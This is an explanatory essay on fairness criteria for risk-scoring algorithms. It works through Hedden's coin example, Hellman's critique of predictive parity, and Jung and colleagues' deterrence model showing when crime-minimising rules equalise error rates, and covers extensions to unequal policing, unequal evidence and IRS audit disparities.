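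In Hedden's example, each person receives a random coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. Each person then goes at random to one of two rooms. The algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It does not use the room, and no other method can be expected to predict better.

Suppose that Room 1 contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while Room 2 contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly in proportion to their labels, ten people in each room get heads. Treating heads as the outcome and a prediction of heads as the flag gives these results:

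| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| Share flagged | 60% | 50% |
| Average score of people who got heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who got tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria, even though the base rates are equal, and satisfies only calibration within groups. Hedden concludes that none of those ten is necessary for fairness. The positive argument for calibration is that without it, the same score would be different evidence about people in different groups. Hedden says only that calibration may be necessary, and doubts that it is sufficient.

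The example refutes the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair, but it is less useful for judging a real disparity. If the 40 people were the whole population, a random draw would put these particular people in these rooms about once in 138 billion tries. An investigator who found such a difference between real groups would rightly suspect that something other than chance had produced it. Hedden, too, accepts that a violated criterion may be some evidence of unfairness.

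Hedden's conclusion is also about predictions, and it leaves open how to act on them. One remedy Hedden suggests for an unjust outcome is to keep the algorithm but apply different risk thresholds to different groups. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still reject a single threshold for all groups.

### Replies in defence of error rates

The law professor Deborah Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that predictive parity is the wrong kind of measure because it concerns what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to treat them. In one of Hellman's examples, a juror is 75% confident that John punched Bill. The juror should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful finding of liability. In another, a doctor treats a baby for rabies after a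 bat gets into the house. The doctor does so because untreated rabies is fatal, even though infection is very unlikely.

Hellman also denies that unequal accuracy is unfair in itself. Suppose an exam measures women's knowledge more reliably than men's. Whether the exam is unfair to men depends on the direction of its errors, since it might give unprepared men good grades.

These points refute Northpointe's defence of COMPAS, because equal PPV does not show that a tool treats two groups fairly, but they are not objections to a common risk threshold. Such a threshold already combines a belief about the person with the consequences of acting on it. The juror in Hellman's example applies a threshold of this kind and sets it higher for crimes than for civil claims.

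Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of the FPR to the FNR across groups. In an invented example, a test has a PPV of about 75% for both the Greens and the Blues, but the ratio is 6.5 for the Greens and 0.14 for the Blues. Most healthy Greens test positive, and most sick Blues test negative. A difference like this may mean that the tool weights the two kinds of mistake differently in each group, but it can also arise when the weights are identical. In the earlier four-grade example, a common 50% threshold gives a ratio of 1 in group A and 0.1 in group B.

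Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect biased data or a tool that compounds an earlier injustice, not as unfair in themselves. Hellman and Hedden largely agree on that point, and unequal ratios are useful as a reason to investigate.

Other replies question the special status of calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that people do not consider a lack of calibration to be unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a weaker condition called Spanning. Every calibrated score meets this condition, and it is compatible with error-rate balance outside trivial cases.

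The common threshold faces a more direct objection when the flag is a verdict. With grade 3 evidence, a 50% threshold convicts a defendant from group A and acquits one from group B. The court has applied the same standard of risk to both, but equally strong evidence leads to different verdicts because more people in group A offend. An innocent defendant from group A has a serious complaint about that, and equal error rates would answer part of it. The complaint has much less force in diabetes screening, where using the group's base rate helps the patient. Hertweck, Viganò, Heitz and Loi likewise argue, in a reply to Hedden summarised in *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023), that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints.

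People also differ from coins in that whether they offend may well depend on what the authority does to offenders. In Jung and colleagues' model, this dependence is enough to reverse the ranking of the two kinds of threshold.

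## The best rule when people respond to it

Jung and colleagues model a court whose only aim is to minimize crime. It gives no weight to fairness or to the harm of convicting innocent people. The best rule for this court still has equal error rates across groups, although predictive values and risk thresholds generally differ between them. The paper uses the language of criminal justice, but the model could also describe a lender or an employer.

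### The baseline model

The court first announces a rule that gives the probability of a flag for every possible signal. The court can see which group each person belongs to, so the rule may differ between groups. Each person then decides whether to commit a crime, their conduct produces a signal, and the court applies the rule it announced.

Three amounts matter to each person, and the court knows none of them: the reward from the crime (ρ), the penalty for being flagged (κ), and the value of their outside option (ω), such as the wage from a legal job. The distribution of these amounts can differ between groups, perhaps because one group has worse job prospects or suffers more stigma from prison. The groups differ in no other way. The signal depends only on conduct, so strong evidence is equally common among offenders in each group, and the same is true when comparing innocent people across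 groups.

Someone who offends expects to receive ρ − κ × TPR. Someone who refrains expects ω − κ × FPR, because the court may flag them anyway. A person therefore offends if

ρ − κ × TPR ≥ ω − κ × FPR

Since TPR − FPR is the disincentive Δ, this rearranges to

Δ ≤ (ρ − ω)/κ

The right-hand side is the net gain from crime as a fraction of the penalty, or "temptation" for short. Suppose a theft is worth 500 to someone, the honest alternative is worth 200, and a flag would cost them 1,000. Their temptation is 0.3, so they steal if Δ is 30 percentage points or less.

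In the formula, raising the FPR weakens deterrence exactly as much as lowering the TPR by the same amount. If the court often punishes innocent people, staying innocent offers less protection.

The crime rate in group g is the share of its members whose temptation is at least Δ, which Jung and colleagues write as H_g(Δ). It falls or stays level as Δ rises. Some people may obey the law under any rule, and others may offend under any rule. For example, no rule can deter someone whose temptation is above 1, because Δ cannot exceed 1.

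### Why one signal threshold serves every group

The court wants to minimise the total number of crimes, which for two groups of sizes N₁ and N₂ is

N₁ × H₁(Δ₁) + N₂ × H₂(Δ₂)

The decision maker can choose a separate rule for each group, so it can treat the two groups as separate problems. In each group, crime is lowest when Δ is as large as the evidence allows. The function H_g determines how much crime remains, but not which rule is best.

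The court can maximize Δ by deciding separately for each signal whether to flag it. Let f_c(s) be the probability (or probability density) of signal *s* for an offender and f_i(s) the same for an innocent person. Flagging everyone with that signal adds f_c(s) to the TPR and f_i(s) to the FPR, so it changes Δ by f_c(s) − f_i(s). The court should flag the signal if this difference is positive, that is, if the likelihood ratio f_c(s)/f_i(s) is above 1. Flagging a signal with a ratio of exactly 1 doesn't change Δ.

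In the earlier example with four grades of evidence, flagging grade 4 adds 45 points to Δ and flagging grade 3 adds 15. Flagging grade 2 would subtract 15, and grade 1 would subtract 45. The best rule therefore flags grades 3 and 4, which gives the Δ of 60 points in the first table of outcomes. The calculation does not use either group's base rate.

The likelihood ratios are the same in both groups, so the best rule is too, and the same rule applied to the same signals produces the same FPR and FNR. This is Theorem 3.1 of *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*. If higher signals always mean stronger evidence of guilt, the rule is a single signal threshold T. The error rates then follow from F_c(T) and F_i(T), the shares of offenders and of innocent people whose signals fall below T:

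TPR = 1 − F_c(T) and FPR = 1 − F_i(T)

(The paper prints the TPR as F_c(T), which is a slip. That expression is the FNR.)

The theorem matters only if some people respond to Δ. If nobody did, crime would be the same under every rule, and a court with this objective would have no reason to prefer one rule over another.

### An example with two groups

The figures in the following example are invented and do not come from Jung and colleagues. Signals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for innocent people and 1 for offenders. Temptation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups and a mean of 0 in group 1 and 0.2 in group 2. If the court flagged people at random, Δ would be zero, and 50% of group 1 and 66% of group 2 would offend.

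The two signal curves cross at 0.5, halfway between their means. Above that point a signal is more common among offenders than among innocent people, so 0.5 is the crime-minimising threshold in both groups. The table compares it with two common risk thresholds. Each cell gives the figure for group 1, then group 2.

| | Signal threshold of 0.5 | Risk threshold of 50% | Risk threshold of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
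| Lowest signal flagged | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.37 / 0.97 | 0.84 / 0.18 |
| FPR | 31% / 31% | 8.5% / 17% | 20% / 43% |
| TPR | 69% / 69% | 35% / 51% | 56% / 79% |
| Δ, in points | 38 / 38 | 27 / 35 | 36 / 37 |
| Crime rate | 22.2% / 35.7% | 29.5% / 38.5% | 23.4% / 37.0% |
| PPV | 39% / 55% | 64% / 66% | 46% / 52% |

Under the signal threshold, the groups have the same error rates but different crime rates, so by Chouldechova's identity their PPVs must differ. The court could equalise PPV at 55% by raising the threshold to 1.14 for group 1 alone. But that would lower Δ in group 1 from 38 points to 32, which would raise the group's crime rate from 22% to 26%.

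The figures for the risk thresholds are harder to calculate, because a person's estimated risk depends on the crime rate, which depends on the rule. Suppose the court starts with group 1's crime rate of 22% and flags only people who are more likely guilty than not, which requires a signal of at least 1.75. This threshold deters few people, so crime rises to 36%. At that crime rate, weaker evidence is enough to put someone's risk above 50%, so the court lowers its signal threshold and crime falls to 26%. If the court keeps adjusting in this way, the crime rate settles at 29.5%, where the rate the court assumes matches the rate its rule produces.

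The 50% risk threshold thus leads to more crime in both groups, although it would minimise mistakes if conduct were fixed. It still makes fewer mistakes here, misclassifying 25% of group 1 and 29% of group 2, compared with 31% of each group under the signal threshold. It also flags far fewer innocent people, but this court gives no weight to that.

The comparison with a 50% threshold overstates the case against common risk thresholds, because 50% is too high for deterrence in either group. If the groups are the same size, a common threshold of 50% raises the overall crime rate by about 5 points, while one of 30% raises it by 1.2. Most of the increase in this example therefore comes from the level of the threshold rather than from using the same one for both groups.

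Equal error rates can also lead to more crime than a common risk threshold. If the court required a signal of 2 from everyone, error rates would be equal, but Δ would be only 14 points and the crime rates would be 39% and 55%. Requiring equal error rates is therefore not enough to ensure less crime.

### Why risk thresholds weaken deterrence

Offenders and innocent people are equally likely to produce a signal at the threshold of 0.5, so the court's estimate of risk for someone at the threshold is just their group's crime rate, 22% in group 1 and 36% in group 2. Jung and colleagues prove that the crime-minimising rule uses the same risk threshold in both groups only if the groups' crime rates are equal.

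When two groups have different crime rates, a common risk threshold can match the crime rate of at most one of them. A 30% threshold requires more evidence than is best for deterrence in group 1 and less in group 2. In group 2, the court flags more people than it would under the signal threshold, yet more people offend, because most of the extra people flagged are innocent, which reduces the advantage of staying innocent.

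Jung and colleagues explain the result by what people can control. A person deciding whether to steal can influence the signal but not their group's crime rate. Information about the group helps the court guess what the person did, but it gives the person no reason to behave differently. When the court lets that information affect its decisions, it responds less well to the signal, which the person can influence, and so deters less crime.

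This reasoning depends on the court keeping to the rule it announced. In group 1, 61% of the people it flags under the crime-minimising rule are innocent. By the time of the trial, the defendant has already decided whether to commit a crime, so a court that considers only the case before it would acquit anyone who was probably innocent. But if potential offenders expect this, the court has in effect adopted the 50% risk threshold, and crime rises. Penn and Patty (2025), in *Classification in Equilibrium*, study this as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. They treat Jung and colleagues' court as a special case and find that an authority can often achieve better social outcomes if it can commit.

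### Earlier versions in the economics of law

Economists studied this problem in courts before anyone studied it in algorithms. In *Crime and Prejudice*, Schrag and Scotchmer (1994) argue that a jury that considers a wrongful conviction at least as bad as a wrongful acquittal will acquit too readily to deter crime as well as possible. A jury that is prejudiced against habitual criminals may instead weaken deterrence by being too harsh. A single risk threshold for all groups can produce both kinds of error, as the 30% threshold does in groups 1 and 2.

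Lando (2002), in *When is the Preponderance of the Evidence Standard Optimal?*, comes even closer to Theorem 3.1. Preponderance of the evidence is the usual standard of proof in civil cases. Lando defines it as a likelihood ratio above 1, whereas some scholars equate it with a probability of guilt above 50%. Under Lando's definition, the court imposes a penalty if the evidence was more likely to arise from a violation than from lawful conduct, and this rule maximises deterrence.

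Lando illustrates the difference with two subcultures, A and B. Hardly anyone in A would consider theft, while almost everyone in B steals when it pays. The police arrest one person from each, with identical evidence against them. The person from B is more likely to be guilty, but Lando concludes that a court interested only in deterrence should give both the same verdict. Otherwise the few potential thieves in A would have little to fear. Lando accepts that the court will sometimes fine people who are probably innocent, but considers this tolerable if a fine only transfers money and so costs society nothing.

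The same principle appears in employment contracts. An employer may know that everybody works hard under a well-designed contract, so poor results must be bad luck. It still has to withhold the bonus when results are poor, even from an employee it believes worked hard, because otherwise nobody would have a reason to work hard.

Lando also does not count a defendant's criminal record as evidence, because it is information about the type of person and not about the act in dispute. This goes further than a rule against using race or sex, and would exclude much of the information that a tool like COMPAS uses. However, the model covers only a single decision. A court that held previous convictions against people might discourage them from committing a first offence, and neither Lando's argument nor Theorem 3.1 accounts for that effect.

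Demougin and Fluet (2002) reach a similar conclusion about negligence in *Preponderance of Evidence*. In their model, the preponderance standard gives people the strongest possible incentive to take care if courts also apply the ordinary rules on which evidence is admissible.

### Whether anyone would rather belong to the other group

The deterrence argument supports equal error rates only as a by-product of reducing crime. Patty and Penn (2023) connect them directly to the interests of the people being classified. They prove that, under certain conditions, a rule has error-rate balance if and only if it is envy-free, meaning that nobody would prefer to be treated as a member of the other group.

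This reasoning assumes that everyone dislikes being flagged and that both groups contain innocent people and offenders. If the FPR is higher in group 2, innocent people in that group would be better off under group 1's rule. The same is true of offenders in group 2 if its TPR is higher. When the groups have the same FPR and the same TPR, switching groups would not change anyone's chance of being flagged, whatever they have done or plan to do.

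In the example, both common risk thresholds give everyone in group 2 a reason to envy group 1, but give nobody in group 1 a reason to envy group 2. Under the 50% threshold, an innocent person in group 2 has a 17% chance of being flagged, compared with 8.5% in group 1. An offender has a 51% chance in group 2 and a 35% chance in group 1. The signal threshold gives nobody in either group a reason for envy.

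Equal disincentives are not enough. A rule with an FPR of 10% and a TPR of 70% in one group, and an FPR of 30% and a TPR of 90% in the other, gives both groups a Δ of 60 points. Everyone in the second group would still prefer to be in the first, where both rates are lower.

The equivalence also requires the consequences of a flag to be unrelated to group membership. If the court fined one group twice as much for the same verdict, people in that group could reasonably envy the other group even if the error rates were equal.

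Envy-freeness partly addresses the complaint of the innocent defendant who faces conviction because more members of their group offend, even if conduct does not respond to the rule. But it compares only how the court treats people, so someone in group 2 may still envy group 1's job prospects. A rule that flags everyone is also envy-free, so the criterion does not protect against a court that treats both groups badly.

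### Conditions for the result

Jung and colleagues list three conditions:

1. Base rates respond rationally to the decision rule.
2. The court observes signals at the same rate in each group.
3. Among people who have behaved in the same way, the signal does not depend on group membership.

They consider the second and third unlikely to hold exactly in most situations. If the police search one group more often, or if the evidence about one group is less reliable, a common threshold may no longer give both groups the same chance of punishment for the same conduct.

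The first condition is also demanding, because people must have some idea of how much an offence would raise their chance of being flagged and be able to act on it. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, say that models of this kind suit ongoing choices such as paying taxes, following regulations or remaining eligible for a benefit. The models do not suit past criminal history or medical diagnoses, because a rule announced today cannot change either.

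Lando adds a requirement that Jung and colleagues do not list: a person who obeys the law must still face possible investigation. The offending condition assumes this because it subtracts the FPR from the TPR. The assumption is reasonable for speeding, careless driving or breach of contract, since a radar gun can misread a lawful driver's speed and a careful driver can have an accident. But if a potential murderer decides not to kill, there is no victim, so there is no investigation and no risk of wrongful conviction for that killing. They might be convicted of somebody else's crime, but that risk is much the same whether or not they commit their own. The court's FPR then has little effect on the decision to offend, and weighing it equally against the TPR no longer maximises deterrence. The model therefore fits tax audits and benefit checks better than it fits many crimes, even though it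 is framed in terms of crime.

If the three conditions hold, an authority that wants to minimise crime should equalise error rates across groups. Jung and colleagues point out that this is easier to test than a common risk threshold. For the threshold test, a regulator has to identify the people in each group who were only just flagged and compare how often they were guilty. Those people are hard to find because the decision-maker may have relied on information the regulator never sees, such as a suspect's demeanour. The regulator can calculate error rates from everyone's cases, but still has to learn who was guilty, including among the people who were not flagged.

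Jung and colleagues also suggest using unequal error rates as a diagnostic. If people respond rationally to a rule and its error rates differ between groups, either the rule does not minimise crime or the second or third condition has failed. If one of those conditions has failed, they say, it may be premature to impose equal error rates on the classifier, and the focus should be on how the authority gathers its evidence. Unequal error rates alone do not show which explanation is correct, and a court may have deliberately chosen a rule that does not minimise crime because it cares about more than the crime rate.

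## When evidence or scrutiny differs between groups

Jung and colleagues extend their model to cases where the court sees evidence about one group more often, or where the evidence about one group is less informative.

### Inspections as a separate decision

In the first extension, the court sees a signal only for people the police have inspected, and it can flag only those people. The court announces its rule. The police, who have too few officers to inspect everyone, then choose what share θ of each group to inspect, while people decide whether to offend. Inspecting only a share θ of a group shrinks the deterrent from Δ to θ × Δ, where Δ now describes inspected people only. Someone offends if θ × Δ is no larger than their temptation.

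Whatever the inspection rates, crime is lowest when Δ is as large as possible, and the same signal threshold achieves this in both groups. The best rule therefore equalises the FPR and TPR among inspected people (Theorem 4.1). This holds whether the court directs the police or the police pursue their own aims. If Δ were smaller than it could be in one group, the court could increase it and some officers could move to the other group, which would reduce crime in both.

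In the group as a whole, though, an innocent person's chance of being flagged is θ × FPR, which is higher in groups the police inspect more.

The police in the model want as many successful inspections as possible, perhaps because arrests win promotions. If one group had a higher crime rate, every officer would prefer to inspect its members, and the extra scrutiny would deter more of them from crime. The two groups therefore end up with equal crime rates, unless the police ignore one group completely.

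This example uses groups 1 and 2 from the previous section, where people in group 2 are on average more tempted to offend. It assumes that the groups are the same size and that the police can inspect half the population. In cells with two figures, the first is for group 1 and the second is for group 2.

| | Police choose whom to inspect | Equal inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Share inspected | 24% / 76% | 50% / 50% |
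| FPR among the inspected | 31% / 31% | 31% / 31% |
| Share of all innocent people flagged | 7% / 23% | 15% / 15% |
| Crime rate | 42.7% / 42.7% | 35.1% / 50.7% |
| Overall crime rate | 42.7% | 42.9% |

When the police choose how much to inspect each group, the inspected cases meet every fairness criterion described so far. Both groups have the same error rates and crime rates, so the PPV is 63% in each and the common signal threshold is also a common risk threshold. Yet an innocent person in group 2 is more than three times as likely to be flagged as one in group 1, and unequal inspection lowers the overall crime rate by only 0.1 points compared with equal inspection.

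Jung and colleagues treat the crime rate as the chance that an inspection succeeds. This is a simplification, because the evidence is noisy and flagging an innocent person also counts as a success. It is harmless when both groups face the same signal threshold, since a larger share of inspections still end in a flag where crime is higher. But a court might set different thresholds to steer the police, and the proof does not cover that case.

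### Whether police incentives reduce crime

The police's choice happens to be the best one in this example. Theorem 4.2 gives the condition for this when the groups' distributions of temptation differ only in their averages. At equal crime rates, moving one officer between such groups prevents as many crimes in one as it allows in the other, so total crime is at either a minimum or a maximum.

Equalising crime rates minimises crime if each increase in scrutiny deters fewer people than the last (H is convex). If each increase deters more people than the last (H is concave), equalising crime rates is the worst allocation, and the police should concentrate on one group. For example, if everybody's temptation rises by 0.4, most people offend. The police's choice then produces a crime rate of 73.1%, compared with 72.7% under equal inspection and 69.9% if they inspect everyone in group 1 and nobody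 in group 2.

The extension builds on Persico's *Racial Profiling, Fairness, and Effectiveness of Policing* (2002), which defines fair policing as inspecting both groups with the same intensity. Persico derives exact conditions under which forcing the police to behave more fairly reduces crime, and these depend on how the two groups' legal earning opportunities are distributed. Persico also considers the stigma of being searched, a cost that Jung and colleagues' model omits for innocent people whom the court later clears.

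Varying scrutiny over time can also be useful. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, show that short, random periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy, and find support in Belgian traffic data.

All of these models depend on inspections deterring people. *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?* examined the sharp fall in police stops in the United States during the pandemic and protests of 2020. Officers found something in a larger share of the remaining stops, as one would expect if they had been stopping the most suspicious people first. But the study also found evidence that stops do not reduce crime, at least in the short run. Without deterrence, extra inspections would not bring the groups' crime rates together.

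### Unequal scrutiny in practice

Tax audits show how much an inspecting agency's aims can matter. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) analyses about 148 million US tax returns and estimates that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the IRS does not know anyone's race. The ratio was similar among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Within that group, the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

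The IRS's main programme for auditing these claimants looks for overclaimed credits. In simulations, choosing audits with this aim led to higher audit rates for Black claimants than for others, while choosing them to detect the most unpaid tax led to lower rates. This is because the largest sums of unpaid tax come from underreported business income, and the claimants responsible for most of it are disproportionately not Black.

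The IRS conducts about 70% of audits by mail and generally disallows a claim if the taxpayer does not reply in time, so an honest claimant who misses the letter can lose the money. Even if such mistakes were equally common per audit in each group, Black claimants would suffer more of them because they are audited more often.

Scrutiny can have a larger effect when a system accumulates evidence. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags a person when a count reaches a threshold, where the average count rises with exposure to surveillance. If the count follows a Poisson distribution and the threshold is 5, doubling an innocent person's average from 1 to 2 raises their chance of a false alert from 0.4% to 5.3%. No common threshold would remove this disparity while exposure differs, but an authority could require more evidence about the group it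 watches more closely, so the paper's conclusion that only equal exposure can remove the disparity is too strong.

### Evidence that is stronger for one group

In the second extension, the court again sees everyone's signal, but the quality of the evidence varies between groups. The court still minimises crime by making Δ as large as possible in each group. If the largest achievable Δ is the same in both groups, the best rule equalises disincentives (Theorem 5.1), but it may no longer equalise error rates.

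For example, suppose strong evidence appears against 60% of offenders and 10% of innocent people in one group, and against 90% and 40% in another. Flagging everyone with strong evidence against them gives both groups the largest possible Δ, 50 points, but the FPRs are 10% and 40%. The court could lower the second group's FPR to 10% by ignoring three-quarters of the strong evidence in that group at random, but this would cut the group's Δ to 12.5 points.

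When evidence or scrutiny differs between groups, the largest achievable Δ usually differs too. Jung and colleagues study signals that have the same bell-like shape in every group (a location-scale family, such as the normal distribution) but can differ in average, in spread, and in how far offending moves them. The result depends on the size of that move relative to the spread. If this ratio is the same in every group, the best rule equalises the FPR, the FNR and Δ, even if one group's signals run higher regardless of conduct, because the court can adjust each group's threshold to compensate.

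Now suppose that offending moves the signal by one standard deviation in group 1, as before, but by two in group 2. The groups are the same size and their temptations have not changed. These are the crime-minimising rule and the best rules that satisfy each criterion:

| Rule | FPR | FNR | Δ, in points | Crime rate | Overall crime rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime-minimising | 31% / 16% | 31% / 16% | 38 / 68 | 22.2% / 16.7% | 19.5% |
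| Equal FPR | 22% / 22% | 41% / 11% | 37 / 67 | 22.9% / 17.4% | 20.2% |
| Equal FNR | 41% / 11% | 22% / 22% | 37 / 67 | 22.9% / 17.4% | 20.2% |
| Equal crime rates | 31% / 5% | 31% / 37% | 38 / 58 | 22.2% / 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Equal Δ | 31% / 1% | 31% / 61% | 38 / 38 | 22.2% / 35.7% | 29.0% |

In the last two rows, the court weakens deterrence in group 2 by raising that group's threshold. Lowering the threshold far enough would have the same effect on crime.

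The crime-minimising rule satisfies none of the criteria. Its PPV also differs, at 39% in group 1 and 52% in group 2. Innocent people in group 1 are nearly twice as likely to be flagged as those in group 2, simply because the evidence about them is worse.

Equal disincentives lead to the most crime of any criterion in the table because no rule can raise Δ above 38 points in group 1, so the court can't make full use of its evidence about group 2. Equal FPRs allow it to use that evidence. Even if the court kept group 1's FPR of 31% for both groups, it would catch 93% of offenders in group 2. For signals of this family, equal FPRs and equal FNRs each lead to less crime than equal disincentives whenever the strength of the evidence differs between groups (Theorem 5.5). Equal FPRs and equal FNRs lead to the same amount of crime if the distribution is symmetric, as it is here (Theorem 5.6).

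Theorem 5.3 covers other kinds of signal. In effect, equal FPRs are guaranteed to do at least as well as equal disincentives only if the court can give the group with better evidence the other group's best FPR and still catch at least as large a share of its offenders as of the other group's. The same condition applies to equal FNRs. It fails in the example of strong evidence above, where a 10% FPR means catching 22.5% of offenders in the second group, compared with 60% in the first.

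Requiring equal FPRs and equal FNRs together leads to much more crime than requiring either alone. Two groups with the same FPR and TPR also have the same Δ, so requiring both in the normal example leads to a crime rate of at least 29.0%, the rate under equal disincentives. The court can achieve that rate by randomising some decisions in group 2 until that group's error rates are as bad as group 1's. Penn and Patty, who also allow signals to differ between groups, use randomisation to equalise error rates in the first stage of their design.

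### Equal crime rates as a criterion

If crime responds to the rule, an authority can also aim for equal crime rates, which would be impossible if base rates were fixed. Jung and colleagues compare this aim with equal disincentives, assuming that group 2 would offend at least as much as group 1 under any given Δ. Equalizing crime rates leads to less crime than equalizing disincentives if and only if the largest achievable Δ in group 2 exceeds that in group 1 by at least some ε > 0 (Theorem 6.1). One sentence in the paper's informal explanation has this inequality backwards.

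With the temptations in the example, ε is about 9 points. The actual difference is 30 points, so equalising crime rates gives a lower overall crime rate, 22.2% rather than 29.0%. If the evidence about both groups were equally weak, the court could equalise crime rates only by letting group 1's rate rise from 22.2% to 35.7%.

In either case, the court achieves equality by deterring one group less than it could, which does nothing for the other group. The exception is when the lowest achievable crime rate is the same in both groups, because the crime-minimising rule then also equalises crime rates (Theorem 6.2). In the example, this would happen if offending moved group 2's signal by about 1.6 standard deviations. The FPRs would still differ, at 31% and 21%, as would the PPVs, at 39% and 52%. With equal base rates, a court could equalise all these rates, but it would not do so if it only wanted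 to minimise crime.

### Error-rate gaps as a diagnostic

Jung and colleagues advise treating a gap in error rates as a possible sign of unequal scrutiny or evidence, and addressing that inequality before constraining the classifier. The normal example supports addressing it first, because forcing the error rates to match would raise crime by almost half without improving the evidence about group 1.

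Earlier decisions are also worth examining. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) shows how discrimination in one decision can create disparities in another, and reports evidence from a field experiment that racial discrimination can accumulate over several rounds of hiring.

However, the gap in error rates misses one of the two problems, unequal scrutiny. In the inspection model, error rates among inspected people are equal across groups no matter how unevenly the police choose whom to inspect, and Jung and colleagues note that these are the rates researchers can calculate from the data. Detecting unequal scrutiny also requires the inspection rates.

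A gap in false positive rates can also appear when neither problem exists, for example when base rates differ and both groups face the same risk threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel reject the idea that a higher false positive rate indicates poorer information about a group. Their Broward County model separated reoffenders from non-reoffenders about equally well among black and white defendants, despite the large gap in false positive rates.

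Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, examined six ways in which groups' data can differ. Equal error rates were guaranteed in only one, where people with the same outcome have the same distribution of evidence in every group, and then only if the predictor ignored group membership. They were not guaranteed in any of the three settings where the recorded features help cause the outcome. Forecasts from a person's history, such as COMPAS, resemble those settings more than a trial does, so the diagnostic suits them poorly.

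The classifier may also be at fault. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide an error-rate gap into three parts, each with its own remedy:

- Bias, when the type of model fits one group worse. A more flexible model may help.
- Variance, when predictions depend too much on which cases were in the training data. More data about the affected group may help.
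- Noise, the error that would remain with the best possible predictor. Reducing it without sacrificing accuracy requires new kinds of information.

Noise seems closest to what Jung and colleagues want to detect, but it is not the same as unequal evidence. In the earlier example with four grades of evidence, the most accurate rule had an FPR of 20% in group A and 5% in group B. Chen and colleagues' method would count the whole gap as noise, even though each grade was equally strong evidence in both groups.

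A more direct test of unequal evidence compares the signals themselves across groups, first among offenders and then among innocent people. Unlike error rates, this comparison does not depend on where the authority sets its threshold. It requires cases whose true outcome is known, and Pfohl and colleagues warn that it can mislead if those cases entered the data differently in each group.

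## How the definition of harm changes the answer

Even when evidence and scrutiny are the same for both groups, the case for equal error rates depends on what the court is trying to reduce. In Jung and colleagues' model, the court tries to minimize only the number of crimes. If it also tries to limit the number of innocent people it flags, the best signal threshold generally differs between groups, and so do the error rates. If it instead maximizes accuracy, the best rule may even encourage crime.

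### The price of a wrongful flag

Economic models of deterrence have often left out wrongful convictions. *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) notes that two early models, by Becker (1968) and Landes (1970), omit them.

Leaving them out makes a large difference in the earlier example with two groups. Under the crime-minimising rule, which flags every signal above 0.5, 78% of group 1 are innocent and the court flags 31% of them, or 24% of the whole group. Under the common risk threshold of 50%, the court wrongly flags only 6% of the group, but the crime rate rises from 22.2% to 29.5%.

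For every 100 people in group 1, the risk threshold flags 18 fewer innocent people and allows about 7 more crimes. It does less harm if a wrongful flag is more than about 0.4 times as bad as a crime (7.3/18.0). In group 2 the figure is 0.29, because the risk threshold flags about 10 fewer innocent people and allows fewer than 3 more crimes. If the groups are the same size, the figure for both together is 0.36.

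Whether a wrongful flag is that bad is a moral question, and the answer surely differs between a parking fine and a prison sentence. Blackstone's ratio of ten to one and the estimates that Chouldechova cites do not settle it, because they compare a wrongful flag with a missed offender, not with a crime. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), which discusses bail, notes that needless detention harms defendants and arguably also violates their rights. It leaves open how to weigh a risk of harm against a risk of violating someone's rights.

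### The best threshold when both harms count

Suppose that a wrongful flag is as bad as λ crimes. The harm per member of a group is then

CR + λ × (1 − CR) × FPR

where CR is the group's crime rate. Jung and colleagues do not analyse this objective, but their method of deciding separately for each signal extends to it.

As before, flagging a narrow band of signals around *s* raises Δ by f_c(s) − f_i(s), per unit of width. This now has two effects:

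- Crime falls by h(Δ) × [f_c(s) − f_i(s)]. Here h(Δ) is the density of people at the margin of offending, whose temptation is exactly Δ. Each person deterred means one crime fewer, but that person is now innocent and may be wrongly flagged, so the net saving is 1 − λ × FPR.
- The court wrongly flags another (1 − CR) × f_i(s) people who were already innocent, at a cost of λ each.

At the best threshold the two effects cancel out:

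h(Δ) × [f_c(s) − f_i(s)] × (1 − λ × FPR) = λ × (1 − CR) × f_i(s)

Dividing by f_i(s) and rearranging gives the likelihood ratio that the court should require:

f_c(s)/f_i(s) = 1 + λ(1 − CR) / [h(Δ)(1 − λ × FPR)]

When λ is zero, the required ratio is 1 in every group, which is Theorem 3.1. When λ is positive, the ratio is above 1, so the court needs stronger evidence than deterrence alone would require. (The last bracket is always positive at the best threshold. If λ × FPR reached 1, the harm would be at least one crime per person, and flagging nobody would do better.)

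The crime rate and the density at the margin are now part of the formula, and both can vary between groups. These are the best rules for the two groups in the example, with group 1 first in each cell:

| Weight on a wrongful flag (λ) | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest signal flagged | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.92 / 0.81 | 1.28 / 1.13 |
| FPR | 31% / 31% | 18% / 21% | 10% / 13% |
| FNR | 31% / 31% | 47% / 42% | 61% / 55% |
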